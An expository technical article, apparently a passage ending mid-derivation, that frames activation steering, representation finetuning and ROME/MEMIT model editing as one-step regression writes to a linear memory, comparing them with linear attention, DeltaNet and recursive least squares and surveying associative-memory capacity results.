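# Steering, Representation Finetuning and Model Editing as One-Step Regression Updates to a Memory

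## What is edited, and what it means to call an edit a regression step

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and its activations, which are numbers it computes from each input. Developers can change a trained model's behaviour by training it further, but that takes computing power and often also changes behaviour they didn't mean to change. Researchers have therefore developed lighter methods that change only a small part of the model. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. Representation finetuning trains a small function to edit the activations without changing the weights. Model editing changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer to a specific question.

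Work on network design suggests a common description for steering, representation finetuning and model editing. Some newer network layers keep a matrix as a memory and update it by one step of regression for each word they read. Regression fits predictions to targets by reducing the squared error. An edit to a trained model likewise puts new content into something that already holds content. Whether it is the same kind of update depends on what the edit changes and how strictly we define "a regression step".

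### Activations and the residual stream

The transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that many editing experiments use, and can have tens of thousands in large models. An activation is the vector that the network computes for one token at one layer.

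Each layer has two parts. The attention part takes information from the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones and moves it to the current token. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither part replaces the token's vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the effect of a layer on a token's vector h as

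h′ = h + a + m

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by applying a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector. At any depth, then, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus every update so far, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. A vector that somebody adds from outside enters the same sum as the layers' own outputs, and all later layers receive it.

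### The edits themselves

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector by running a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recording the activations at one layer and subtracting one set from the other. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model continued a different text. Without the vector, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult; with it, the model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The same technique works on personality traits such as sycophancy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a negative strength suppresses the trait. Anthropic used a similar method for *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a demonstration model that brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.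 Anthropic strengthened one feature that the model already computed, which is not quite the same as adding one fixed vector everywhere.

Representation finetuning replaces the fixed vector with a trained function. In *ReFT* (2024), which named the method, an edit consists of a function, a layer and a set of token positions. Training adjusts only the function. To make a model better at arithmetic problems, for example, *ReFT* trains such functions on worked solutions and applies them to the first few and last few tokens of each question. The function takes the activation it will change as input, so two questions can get different edits. LoReFT, the main version, sets a few coordinates of the activation to learned targets.

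The usual example of model editing changes where a model places a landmark. GPT models complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME to change a single matrix in a middle-layer MLP so that the model placed the tower in Paris. They designed the change to disturb other stored facts as little as possible.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares two kinds of edit. An activation edit changes h to h + δh, and a weight edit changes W to W + δW. A weight edit also changes activations, because adding a constant δW to W shifts the layer's output for input h by δW·h, which varies with the input.

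### A matrix as a memory

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) introduces associative memory with the example of a friend's name calling up an impression of the friend. The cue is the key and the response is the value. A memory is any function that takes each stored key to something close to its value. In a linear memory, that function is multiplication by a matrix W, so the readout for a key k is Wk. *Depth Memory* (2026) traces the idea to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. Attention also computes vectors called "keys" and "values", but these need not be the keys and values of the memory being discussed. When Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP as a linear memory, the key is the vector that enters that matrix and the value is the vector that comes out.

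Storing a pair means choosing W so that Wk is close to the desired value v. The difference v − Wk is the prediction error, and the usual loss is the squared error, ½‖v − Wk‖². Regression means choosing W to make this loss small over all the pairs. A gradient step makes partial progress by moving W some distance in the direction in which a small change to its entries lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose a memory with weights W = (2, 0) returns a single number. For the key k = (1, 0) it returns 2, so if the wanted value is 5, the prediction error is 3. Only the first entry of W affects this readout, so a gradient step changes only that entry. A step of size one half gives W = (3.5, 0), which halves the error, and a step of size one gives W = (5, 0), which removes it. Writing to the memory in proportion to the prediction error is called the delta rule.

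Now take another key, q = (0.6, 0.8). The full step raises its readout from 1.2 to 3, though the edit was not meant to change it. The rise of 1.8 is the prediction error, 3, times the overlap (dot product) of q and k, 0.6. A key at right angles to k would have kept its old readout. Interference is the side effect that one write has on another key's readout.

In the example one new pair arrived and the memory had to absorb it without starting over. That is online learning, in which data come one at a time and the learner updates after each. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) applies the idea to text by treating the tokens as a stream of key-value pairs and the memory matrix as the parameters that learn from them. What should each update aim for? Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, answer with a trade-off. The new memory is the matrix that minimises

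distance from the old memory + β × error on the new pair

They call the first term stability and the second plasticity, and β sets the balance between them. When both terms are squared distances, the problem has an exact solution, which *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2010) derives for a memory with a single output. The solution is a gradient step on the squared error, with step size β / (1 + β‖k‖²). With β = 1 and the key above, the step size is one half and the new memory is (3.5, 0), midway between the old answer and the new one. A larger β moves the readout closer to 5.

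So one gradient step of a suitable size can exactly solve the problem of fitting one new pair while keeping the matrix near its old values. But the matrix's old answers can still change. The full step above was the smallest change to W that could fit the new pair, and it still moved the readout for q from 1.2 to 3. Protecting the old answers requires some information about which keys are in use. Recursive least squares, an online method that keeps the exact regression solution for all pairs so far, maintains this information as it runs. ROME gets it from statistics on a sample of Wikipedia text.

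### Two things that go by the name of memory

The weight matrices of a trained model are a memory in the ordinary sense. They stay the same from one input to the next, and any change to them lasts until someone changes them again. For example, if someone edits a matrix to change the model's output about where the Space Needle is, every user of that copy of the model gets the edited matrix.

The residual stream is a much shorter-lived memory. The model builds it anew for each token, starting from that token's initial vector. Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to memory because information that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer actively removes it. They also found hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading it and writing out its negative. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) likewise calls the stream the model's working memory,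 and proposes a network in which each layer reads part of the stream, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. An ordinary transformer layer computes an output and adds it to the stream without any such built-in comparison.

Because of this difference in lifetime, the developer has to add a steering vector again at each run, and the original model is back when they stop. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) includes reversibility among its criteria for comparing ways to adapt a model. It describes methods that leave the weights alone as easy to undo and finetuning as hard to undo, and treats this as almost too obvious to measure. An edit to the activations at a single token can still influence the rest of the text, because attention lets later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, but it does not carry over to an unrelated conversation.

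Layers that learn by regression as they process a sequence have a memory with an intermediate lifetime. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call its contents fast weights, to distinguish them from the slow weights learned in training. Fast weights form a matrix, as ordinary weights do, but the matrix starts at zero and changes with every token.

Anyone who calls steering a write to a linear memory therefore needs to say which memory is being written to. *ReFT* notes in a footnote that the residual stream is "weightless", meaning that it has no matrix to change. One option is to treat the edit as a change to a neighbouring layer's weights or its bias (the constant vector a layer may add to its output). Another is to treat the stream's own vector as the memory, with directions in it serving as keys. These two interpretations may lead to different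 expectations about how many edits the memory can hold and how long they last.

### How much "is a regression step" can mean

The statement that an edit is a regression step can have any of three strengths.

1. The edit has the same algebraic form as a regression step.
2. The edit minimises a stated regression loss.
3. The theory of such steps predicts what happens to the model.

Sameness of form is easy to come by. A gradient step on the squared error of one pair changes W by a vector times the key, an outer product. But so does a gradient step on any other loss that depends on W only through the readout Wk. *Nested Learning* (2025) can for this reason describe the ordinary training of a linear layer as writing to an associative memory. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give a broader formula still. They write steering, weight finetuning and LoRA (a method that trains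 a compact, low-rank addition to a weight matrix) as cases of

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where b is the layer's bias and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the change. Steering alters only b. The formula is correct, and it allows a fair comparison between methods that researchers usually study apart. It would fit any change whatever to the weights and bias of a linear layer, though, so fitting it is no evidence of regression.

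The second claim is stronger, provided that one is strict about which losses count. Irie and Gershman list the losses behind a range of update rules. The oldest rule in their list adds the outer product of value and key without checking what the memory already returns. It is a gradient step on −vᵀWk, which keeps falling as the readout grows in the direction of v. This loss contains no target that the memory could reach, and no prediction error. Any change D to a matrix W is a gradient step on *some* loss, because one can always use −⟨D, W⟩, the negative sum of the products of matching entries. Requiring the loss to be the squared error is not quite enough either, because one can take any edit and make the error zero by defining v as whatever the edited matrix returns for k. The claim has content only if the key and the value come from somewhere other than the finished edit.

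Even with a proper loss, the running system can be only an approximation to the derived solution. Liu and colleagues derive their layer as the exact minimiser of the trade-off between stability and plasticity. They then drop the parts of the update that mix different coordinates of the key, so that the layer can process text in parallel.

Prediction is the hardest requirement to meet, because regression theory describes a memory and people want to predict the behaviour of a whole model. Many further layers, most of them nonlinear, lie between the edited layer and the output. Xu and colleagues measured how behaviour changes with the strength of an edit in two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As strength grew from zero, the models' preference for the target concept (the log-odds of a completion that shows it over one that shows the opposite) rose linearly at first, then bent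 and levelled off. Their ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer peaked near zero strength and declined on either side. The curves looked much alike for steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes. Xu and colleagues explain this regularity by assuming that strong edits push activations out of the region that later layers can handle, and they fit curves built on that assumption. A linear memory has no such region, so its readout would keep changing linearly as the strength increased.

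Some predictions also fail to distinguish regression from other kinds of update. Interference proportional to key overlap follows from the outer-product form alone, so it also occurs with an additive write, which does not depend on the stored content. Writing the same pair twice is a better test. A second full delta-rule step changes nothing because the prediction error is already zero, whereas a second additive write doubles the pair's contribution.

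## A layer that learns by regression as it reads: linear attention and DeltaNet

Some working language models replace attention with layers that use additive or delta-rule writes. The design of such a layer specifies its memory matrix, keys, values and update rule, so we don't have to guess the regression problem. That makes these layers a good standard for judging edits to trained models.

### From attention to a memory matrix

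An ordinary attention layer keeps the key and value of every token so far. For each new token, it also computes a query vector q and takes its dot product with every stored key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values. Softmax exaggerates the differences between scores, so a few tokens with high scores can dominate the average. The drawback is that the store of keys and values grows with the text, and the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

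Irie and Gershman work out what happens when one simply deletes the softmax. The output becomes the sum of the values, each multiplied by the overlap of its key with q:

v₁(k₁ᵀq) + v₂(k₂ᵀq) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

The bracket on the right does not contain q, so the layer can add it up as it goes along. It is a matrix of fixed size, and each new token adds one outer product to it:

W ← W + vkᵀ

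This is the simplest form of linear attention. Practical versions usually transform the keys and queries first, and some rescale the output. The algebra also shows that, without the softmax, the fixed-size matrix can return everything that an ever-growing list of keys and values can.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) pointed out that the result is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a network with slow weights learns to program the fast weights of another. The slow weights turn each token into a key, a value and a query. The key and value then change the fast weights, which here are the matrix W. Because each change is an outer product, the slow network can update a thousand-by-thousand matrix by producing two vectors of a thousand numbers instead of a million separate entries.

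### The two writes as gradient steps

The additive write is a gradient descent step of size one on the loss −vᵀWk. The gradient with respect to W is −vkᵀ, so the step adds vkᵀ to W. This gradient doesn't depend on W, so the write is the same whatever W already stores.

With half the squared error, ½‖v − Wk‖², the gradient is −(v − Wk)kᵀ. A step of size η gives

W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

DeltaNet, which *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* introduced, makes this update once per token. Multiplying out the bracket gives another way to see it:

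W ← W(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

The factor I − ηkkᵀ erases part of what the memory held along k and leaves everything orthogonal to k unchanged. The last term then adds the new value.

Linear attention's additive rule and the delta rule coincide when the memory starts empty and all the pairs are written at once. Wang and colleagues start from W = 0 and take a single gradient step on the squared error of all the pairs together. Every readout is zero, so every prediction error is just v, and the step produces the sum of the outer products. This sum is linear attention, which is therefore also a regression step under these conditions. A trained model's memory is never empty in this sense. When somebody edits the model, an additive write of size η differs from a delta-rule write by η(Wk)kᵀ, which is zero only if the memory returns zero for k.

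DeltaNet meets the requirement that the key and value come from somewhere other than the finished update, because the slow weights compute both from the token before the write. Training adjusts the slow weights to make the whole model predict text better, so v is whatever vector helps with that, rather than a correct answer for the layer to learn. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) states that the squared error defines the write rule and adds nothing to the training objective. It also shows that the choice of pairs changes the regression problem. DeltaNet pairs the key and value of the same token, while the paper's own layers pair each value with the *previous* token's key, so that the memory learns to predict what comes next.

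### Step size and forgetting

After one write with step size η, the prediction error for key k is the old error times 1 − η‖k‖², as multiplying the updated matrix by k shows. A step size of 1/‖k‖² makes this factor zero, so the new value overwrites the old one. A step between 1/‖k‖² and 2/‖k‖² overshoots the target but still reduces the error, and a larger step increases it. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the step to a gain between 0 and 2, divided by the squared length of the key (plus small stabilising terms). The overwriting update is called normalised least mean squares in engineering and Kaczmarz's method, from 1937, in optimisation.

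DeltaNet's slow weights compute a step size η for each token, so the layer can write some tokens strongly and nearly skip others. The original design kept η between 0 and 1. With keys of length one, which Irie and Gershman recommend, η = 1 exactly overwrites what the memory holds along k. They also recommend extending the range to 2, because a step size above 1 flips the sign of what the memory held along k, which allows computations that the smaller range rules out.

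Many layers also have a forgetting gate, which multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before each write. In RetNet the number is a constant, in Mamba-2 it depends on the current token, and gated linear attention computes a separate one for each row of the matrix. Wang and colleagues interpret the gate as weighted regression, in which a pair counts for less the older it is. For a layer that takes one gradient step per token, decay follows from adding a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss:

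W ← (1 − ηλ)W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

They show that Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a forgetting gate, is the same update with its parameters renamed. The gate decays all stored content at the same rate, whereas the delta rule erases only along k. Irie and Gershman note that Gated DeltaNet did better than DeltaNet on language modelling, but they found that decay hurt in some unpublished experiments with computer games. Decay would make little sense in model editing, since shrinking a trained weight matrix would weaken everything the model had learned.

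### Two keys that overlap

A memory with a single output shows where one-step regression falls short. Let its weight vector w start at zero. The key k₁ = (1, 0) should return 1, and the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) should return 0. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6.

Overwriting at k₁ gives w = (1, 0). The readout for k₂ is now 0.6 instead of 0, so its prediction error is −0.6. Overwriting at k₂ adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives w = (0.64, −0.48). The readout for k₂ is now 0, but the readout for k₁ has fallen from 1 to 0.64. In the opposite order, the write at k₂ does nothing, because an empty memory already returns 0. The write at k₁ then gives w = (1, 0), and the readout for k₂ is wrong by 0.6.

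The additive write also ends at (1, 0), whatever the order. A target of zero contributes a zero outer product, so an additive memory cannot record that k₂ should return zero.

But the memory can store both pairs exactly, since the vector w = (1, −0.75) returns 1 for the first key and 0 for the second. Repeatedly overwriting the values at the two keys in turn converges to this vector. The first readout is 0.64 after one round, 0.87 after two and 0.95 after three, because each round multiplies the remaining error by the squared overlap, 0.36. A layer that processes each token once performs only the first round.

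### Recursive least squares

For a whole set of pairs, linear regression has a standard solution:

W = (sum of vkᵀ) × (sum of kkᵀ)⁻¹

In the example the first factor is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the inverse gives (1, −0.75). The matrix being inverted is, up to a constant, the covariance C of the stored keys. Linear attention keeps the first factor and replaces the inverse with the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues call this a crude simplification that suits the hardware, and it is exact only if the keys are at right angles to each other and have length one. Without the inverse, the readout can also grow as the text gets longer, which explains why designers of linear attention found they had to normalise its output.

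Recursive least squares arrives at the exact solution one pair at a time. Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, derive it in a form that is easy to compare with the delta rule. Suppose that W is already the best fit to all earlier pairs, and write e for the prediction error v − Wk on the new one. The best change D to the matrix is the one that minimises

½‖e − Dk‖² + ½(sum of ‖Dkᵢ‖² over the earlier keys) + (ε/2)‖D‖²

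The first term is the error that remains on the new pair. The middle term adds up the squared changes in what the earlier keys return, and the last one, with a small ε, keeps D from becoming needlessly large. This simple form depends on W having been the best fit beforehand: at a minimum, a small change to W alters the old loss only to second order. The solution is

D = e(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk), with P = (C + εI)⁻¹

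where C is the plain sum of kkᵀ over the earlier keys.

The delta rule would have added a multiple of ekᵀ, but here Pk replaces k. Multiplying by P shrinks the parts of k in directions that earlier keys have used heavily and keeps the parts in unused directions large. In the example, k₁ has used only the first coordinate. For a small ε, Pk₂ therefore points almost exactly along (0, 1), so the write changes w from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75), and reading with k₁ still returns 1.

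Setting C to zero in the formula turns D into ekᵀ/(ε + ‖k‖²), which is a delta-rule write and, as ε shrinks, an overwrite. The delta rule is thus recursive least squares without a record of the earlier keys. Keeping that record requires a second matrix, P, with an update of its own after each pair:

P ← P − (Pk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Neither matrix grows with the text, and no step needs a fresh matrix inversion.

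Exact least squares has a drawback for editing because it averages a key's old and new values. If a key arrives first with value v₁ and later with v₂, least squares gives both equal weight, while an overwrite returns v₂. Someone changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris wants only the new value. An edit should therefore replace the value at one key and minimize the squared error on the others, which is how ROME poses the problem.

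Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with changing data. They generated 256 keys in 64 dimensions from a random process that changed its behaviour a quarter of the way through, and had several layers predict each next key. Linear attention did worst, as one would expect when the coordinates of the keys are correlated. Recursive least squares without forgetting kept a high error long after the change because it could not discount the early data, while softmax attention adapted quickly.

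### Three design choices

Wang and colleagues place all these layers in one scheme, test-time regression. They classify each layer by how much weight it gives each stored pair, what kind of function its memory can be, and how it reduces the loss.

| Layer | Weight of each pair | Memory function | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | equal | linear | one gradient step on all pairs, from zero |
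| Mamba-2, gated linear attention | lower with age | linear | one gradient step on all pairs, from zero |
| DeltaNet | equal | linear | one gradient step per pair |
| Gated DeltaNet | equal, with a penalty on the matrix | linear | one gradient step per pair |
| Recursive least squares | equal | linear | exact solution |
| Test-time training layers | equal | may be nonlinear, such as a small MLP | gradient steps |
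| Softmax attention | higher for keys near the query | a constant | exact solution |

The "equal" in DeltaNet's row describes the loss it starts from. In practice, recent pairs count for more because later writes partly undo earlier ones. Softmax attention is also a regression, in which the memory may return only a constant for each query. The constant with the least weighted squared error is the weighted average of the values, which is what softmax attention computes. When keys and queries have length one, the softmax weights depend only on the distance between key and query, and taking this average is kernel smoothing, a textbook method.

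When editing a trained model, the function is normally the existing weight matrix. An edit can still differ from DeltaNet in its regression weights or its fitting method and remain a regression. But the scheme is so broad that knowing a method belongs to it predicts little about that method. For example, softmax attention belongs to it but has no fixed-size matrix that could fill up.

### How many pairs fit

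When an additive memory is queried with one of its own keys, of length one, it returns the right value plus crosstalk. The crosstalk is the sum of all the other values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. For arbitrary values, it is zero only if the keys are at right angles to each other, and a d-dimensional space has at most d such directions. The exact regression solution only requires the keys to be linearly independent. But at most d keys can be linearly independent, so the limit on exact storage is still d.

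Past that ceiling, crosstalk is unavoidable. In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) prove that an additive memory with mean squared crosstalk c² can hold at most d(1 + c²) pairs, whatever encoder produces the keys. With twice as many pairs as dimensions, c² is at least 1, so the crosstalk is typically as large as the value itself.

Early experiments are consistent with this account. In a synthetic retrieval test from *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, linear attention with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 associations. When the test assigned new values to old keys, the delta rule worked but additive writes failed. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using models with 44 million parameters.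 Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 38.3 with additive writes, 35.2 with the delta rule and 34.1 for a standard transformer, so changing only the write rule closed about three quarters of the gap. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) later made DeltaNet practical to train on long texts, and also credits the delta rule with better recall from a memory of a given size. Results for recursive least squares match the theory too. Morrill and Zemel's memory recalled sequences perfectly when their length did not exceed the number of dimensions, and its recall declined gradually beyond that.

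All of these counts require the memory to return the right vector, or something close to it. A language model can often make do with less. It compares its output vector with a fixed list of candidates and needs the right one to score highest, which researchers call top-1 retrieval. By this standard a matrix can hold far more than d pairs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that for n random keys and n random targets the boundary lies at

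d² = 2n log n

with the natural logarithm. When d² is above this by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly retrieves all n pairs, and when it is below by any fixed percentage, almost certainly none does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same boundary independently. They used a simplified problem in which every key has its own separate set of competing targets, and both its capacity and its best solutions match those of the original.

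There is so much more room because comparing the output with one candidate picks up only the crosstalk in that candidate's direction. Crosstalk from n random pairs has a squared length of about n/d, so with many more pairs than dimensions it is much longer than the value. But it is spread over d directions, so it contributes only about √n/d to a single wrong candidate's score, while the right candidate scores about 1. The logarithm enters because the right candidate has to score higher than all n − 1 wrong ones, and the largest of n such random scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size. Setting this largest score, √(2 log n) · √n/d, equal to 1 gives the boundary.

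Barnfield and colleagues show that an additive memory needs d² to exceed 8n log n, four times what the best matrix needs. Near the lower figure, an additive memory already recalls most keys correctly, but a small minority suffer from unusually bad crosstalk. To prove that a better matrix exists, they store everything additively in most of the dimensions and reserve a few. They then measure how far the right candidate for each failing key is from having the top score, and add a correction of matching size in the reserved dimensions. This resembles the delta rule in that the size of the write depends on the memory's current errors. Additive storage gives the right candidates high scores on average, but with a wide spread. Giorlandino and colleagues find that in the best matrices, the right candidates score just above the level that the strongest competitor reaches, so little capacity is used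 to make the margin larger than necessary.

They also studied matrices of limited rank, which are products of two thinner matrices. The boundary value of n log n/d² is 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter, so halving the rank reduces the capacity by less than a tenth. For limited rank, they prove that these capacities are achievable in the original problem, but whether higher ones are possible remains open.

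Relaxing the standard further removes the logarithm. Barnfield and colleagues consider a target successful if its score beats the *average* of its strongest competitors, say the top 1%, which guarantees it a place in the top 1% of the list. The number of pairs can then grow in proportion to d². Putting d = 1,000 into the various formulas gives these rough figures:

| What counts as retrieval | Memory | Pairs, for d = 1,000 |
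|---|---|---|
| exact value, any values | additive, keys at right angles | 1,000 |
| exact value, any values | least squares, independent keys | 1,000 |
| right target scores highest | additive | 13,000 |
| right target scores highest | best possible matrix | 46,500 |
| target beats the average of the top 1% | best fit to this criterion | 123,000 |
| target beats the average of the top 10% | best fit to this criterion | 246,000 |

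The same million numbers can store a thousand pairs or a quarter of a million, depending on what counts as correct recall. The last two rows also allow a vanishing fraction of keys to fail. The figures come from formulas for very large d, and results at real sizes differ noticeably. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the matrices they trained stored more than the formula predicts, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3n log log n to the boundary, which would also raise the predicted capacity.

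These thresholds are an upper limit for the delta rule. They give the conditions under which a suitable matrix exists, but a layer that sees each pair only once may not reach it, as the two-key example showed. How many edits can be made successfully to a trained language model is a separate, empirical question, because its matrices already store content when editing starts.

The theorems also assume random keys, which is a milder idealisation than it may seem. Giorlandino and colleagues show that the boundary does not move if some coordinates of the keys vary more than others, or vary together, because the best matrix can compensate for any such covariance. Additive writes cannot compensate for it. Similarity between particular keys is a harder problem. Abdulla and colleagues point out that modern encoders give related facts similar keys by design, which lets a memory answer a paraphrase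 of the question it stored but also produces crosstalk between the facts.

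## Rewriting one fact: ROME and MEMIT

Rewriting a fact is the edit to a trained model that comes closest to what a DeltaNet layer does, because it changes an actual matrix using an update derived from a regression problem. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) picks a matrix, computes a key for the subject, searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, and stores the key-value pair in the matrix. Only the last stage is a regression step.

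### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to hide what the prompt is about. The third repeats the second but restores one internal activation to its value from the first. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information needed for the answer.

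Across 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly without noise, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered no more than 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name. They edited the MLP at layer 18, near the centre of the effect.

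### Finding the key and the value

The key is the vector that enters the MLP's second matrix at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, it has 6,400 entries. The key depends somewhat on the preceding text, so ROME puts 20 short random texts in front of the subject and averages the resulting keys. Without these prefixes, ROME's overall score on the tests described below fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

To find the value, ROME replaces the MLP's output at that token with a free vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent, keeping all weights fixed. The loss has two parts. One is low when the model gives the new answer, "Paris", after each of the random prefixes. The other penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The vector after at most 20 gradient steps is the target value v.

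So k and v both exist before the write, which is necessary for the regression claim to be meaningful. But in DeltaNet the slow weights produce v in a single pass, with no search.

### The write

Let e = v − Wk be the prediction error and D the change to the matrix. ROME requires Dk = e, so that the new readout is exactly v. Many changes satisfy this, and ROME takes the one that least disturbs the readouts of ordinary keys kᵢ, which means minimising the sum of ‖Dkᵢ‖². That sum depends on the ordinary keys only through C, the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier vector Λ for the constraint, gives DC = Λkᵀ, so D = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes Λ as e/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the write is

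W ← W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Meng and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that training had left W as the least-squares fit to some unknown set of keys and values. That assumption is doubtful, because training minimises errors in predicting text, not squared errors at one matrix. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula without it, requiring only that the edited matrix keep returning what it returned before, as in the derivation above.

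If C is the identity matrix, the write becomes

W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

which is exactly a DeltaNet overwrite. For any other C, ROME is still an overwrite, but in different coordinates. One first multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which makes the ordinary keys vary equally in all directions, and then applies the delta rule.

To see the effect of C, suppose a memory with one output has a prediction error of 3 at the key k = (1, 1). Ordinary keys use the first coordinate much more than the second, so their average kᵢkᵢᵀ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. A plain overwrite adds (1.5, 1.5) to the weights, while ROME adds (0.3, 2.7). Both raise the readout for k by 3. The mean squared disturbance to ordinary keys is 22.5 for the plain overwrite and 8.1 for ROME, even though ROME's weight change has a larger Euclidean norm. ROME disturbs them less because it puts most of the change on the second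 coordinate, which they use less.

The readout for any other key q moves by e × (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Interference still depends on the overlap between q and k, now measured using C⁻¹. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys in Wikipedia text, sampling from all tokens rather than only names. Using C therefore limits changes to ordinary inputs on average, but it gives no special protection to a subject whose key resembles the edited one, such as another landmark in the same city.

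### A write at the wrong key

The released code for ROME did not quite compute this formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key k in some places and the key k′ of the bare prompt, without a prefix, in others:

W ← W + (v − Wk′)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k′)

This version still returns v for k′, but it is no longer the change that disturbs the memory least. It can also be very large, because its denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k′, can come close to zero when the two keys differ. The correct denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive.

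For some facts the denominator was very small, and a single edit then wrecked the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 in these cases on GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 in normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. In nearly all these cases the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its keys are quite different from those of later tokens.

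Using the averaged key throughout removed the collapse, but only 5% of the problematic edits then took effect in GPT-2 XL. The test prompts began with the subject, so they produced the unusual key, where the edit had stored nothing. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompts, all of the edits worked, though paraphrased questions still succeeded only 17% of the time. The associative-memory account explains these failures well. The edit stores a value at one key, and a prompt that produces a distant key does not retrieve it.

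### Many facts in one write

MEMIT extends ROME to batches. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the prediction errors v − Wk as the columns of R. They then look for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on the old and new pairs together. At the minimum, the change Δ satisfies

Δ(C₀ + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ

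where C₀ is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the old keys. The solution is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The factor RKᵀ is the sum of the delta-rule writes for all the new pairs, each computed from the same unedited matrix, so it is one gradient step on the new pairs' squared error. The inverse corrects that step for overlaps with the old keys and among the new ones. The result is a step of Newton's method, which minimises a quadratic loss in a single step. A batch write therefore avoids the problem DeltaNet had with two overlapping keys, where the second write partly undid the first.

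Nobody knows which keys training "stored", so MEMIT sets C₀ to λ times the average kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. With the usual setting for GPT-J, λ = 15,000, the existing content counts as much as 15,000 ordinary tokens. In experiments, raising λ preserved more of the original behaviour and made the edits less effective, as expected.

For a single edit, K is one column k and R is one column e. A standard identity for inverting such a matrix (Sherman–Morrison) turns the formula into

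Δ = e(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

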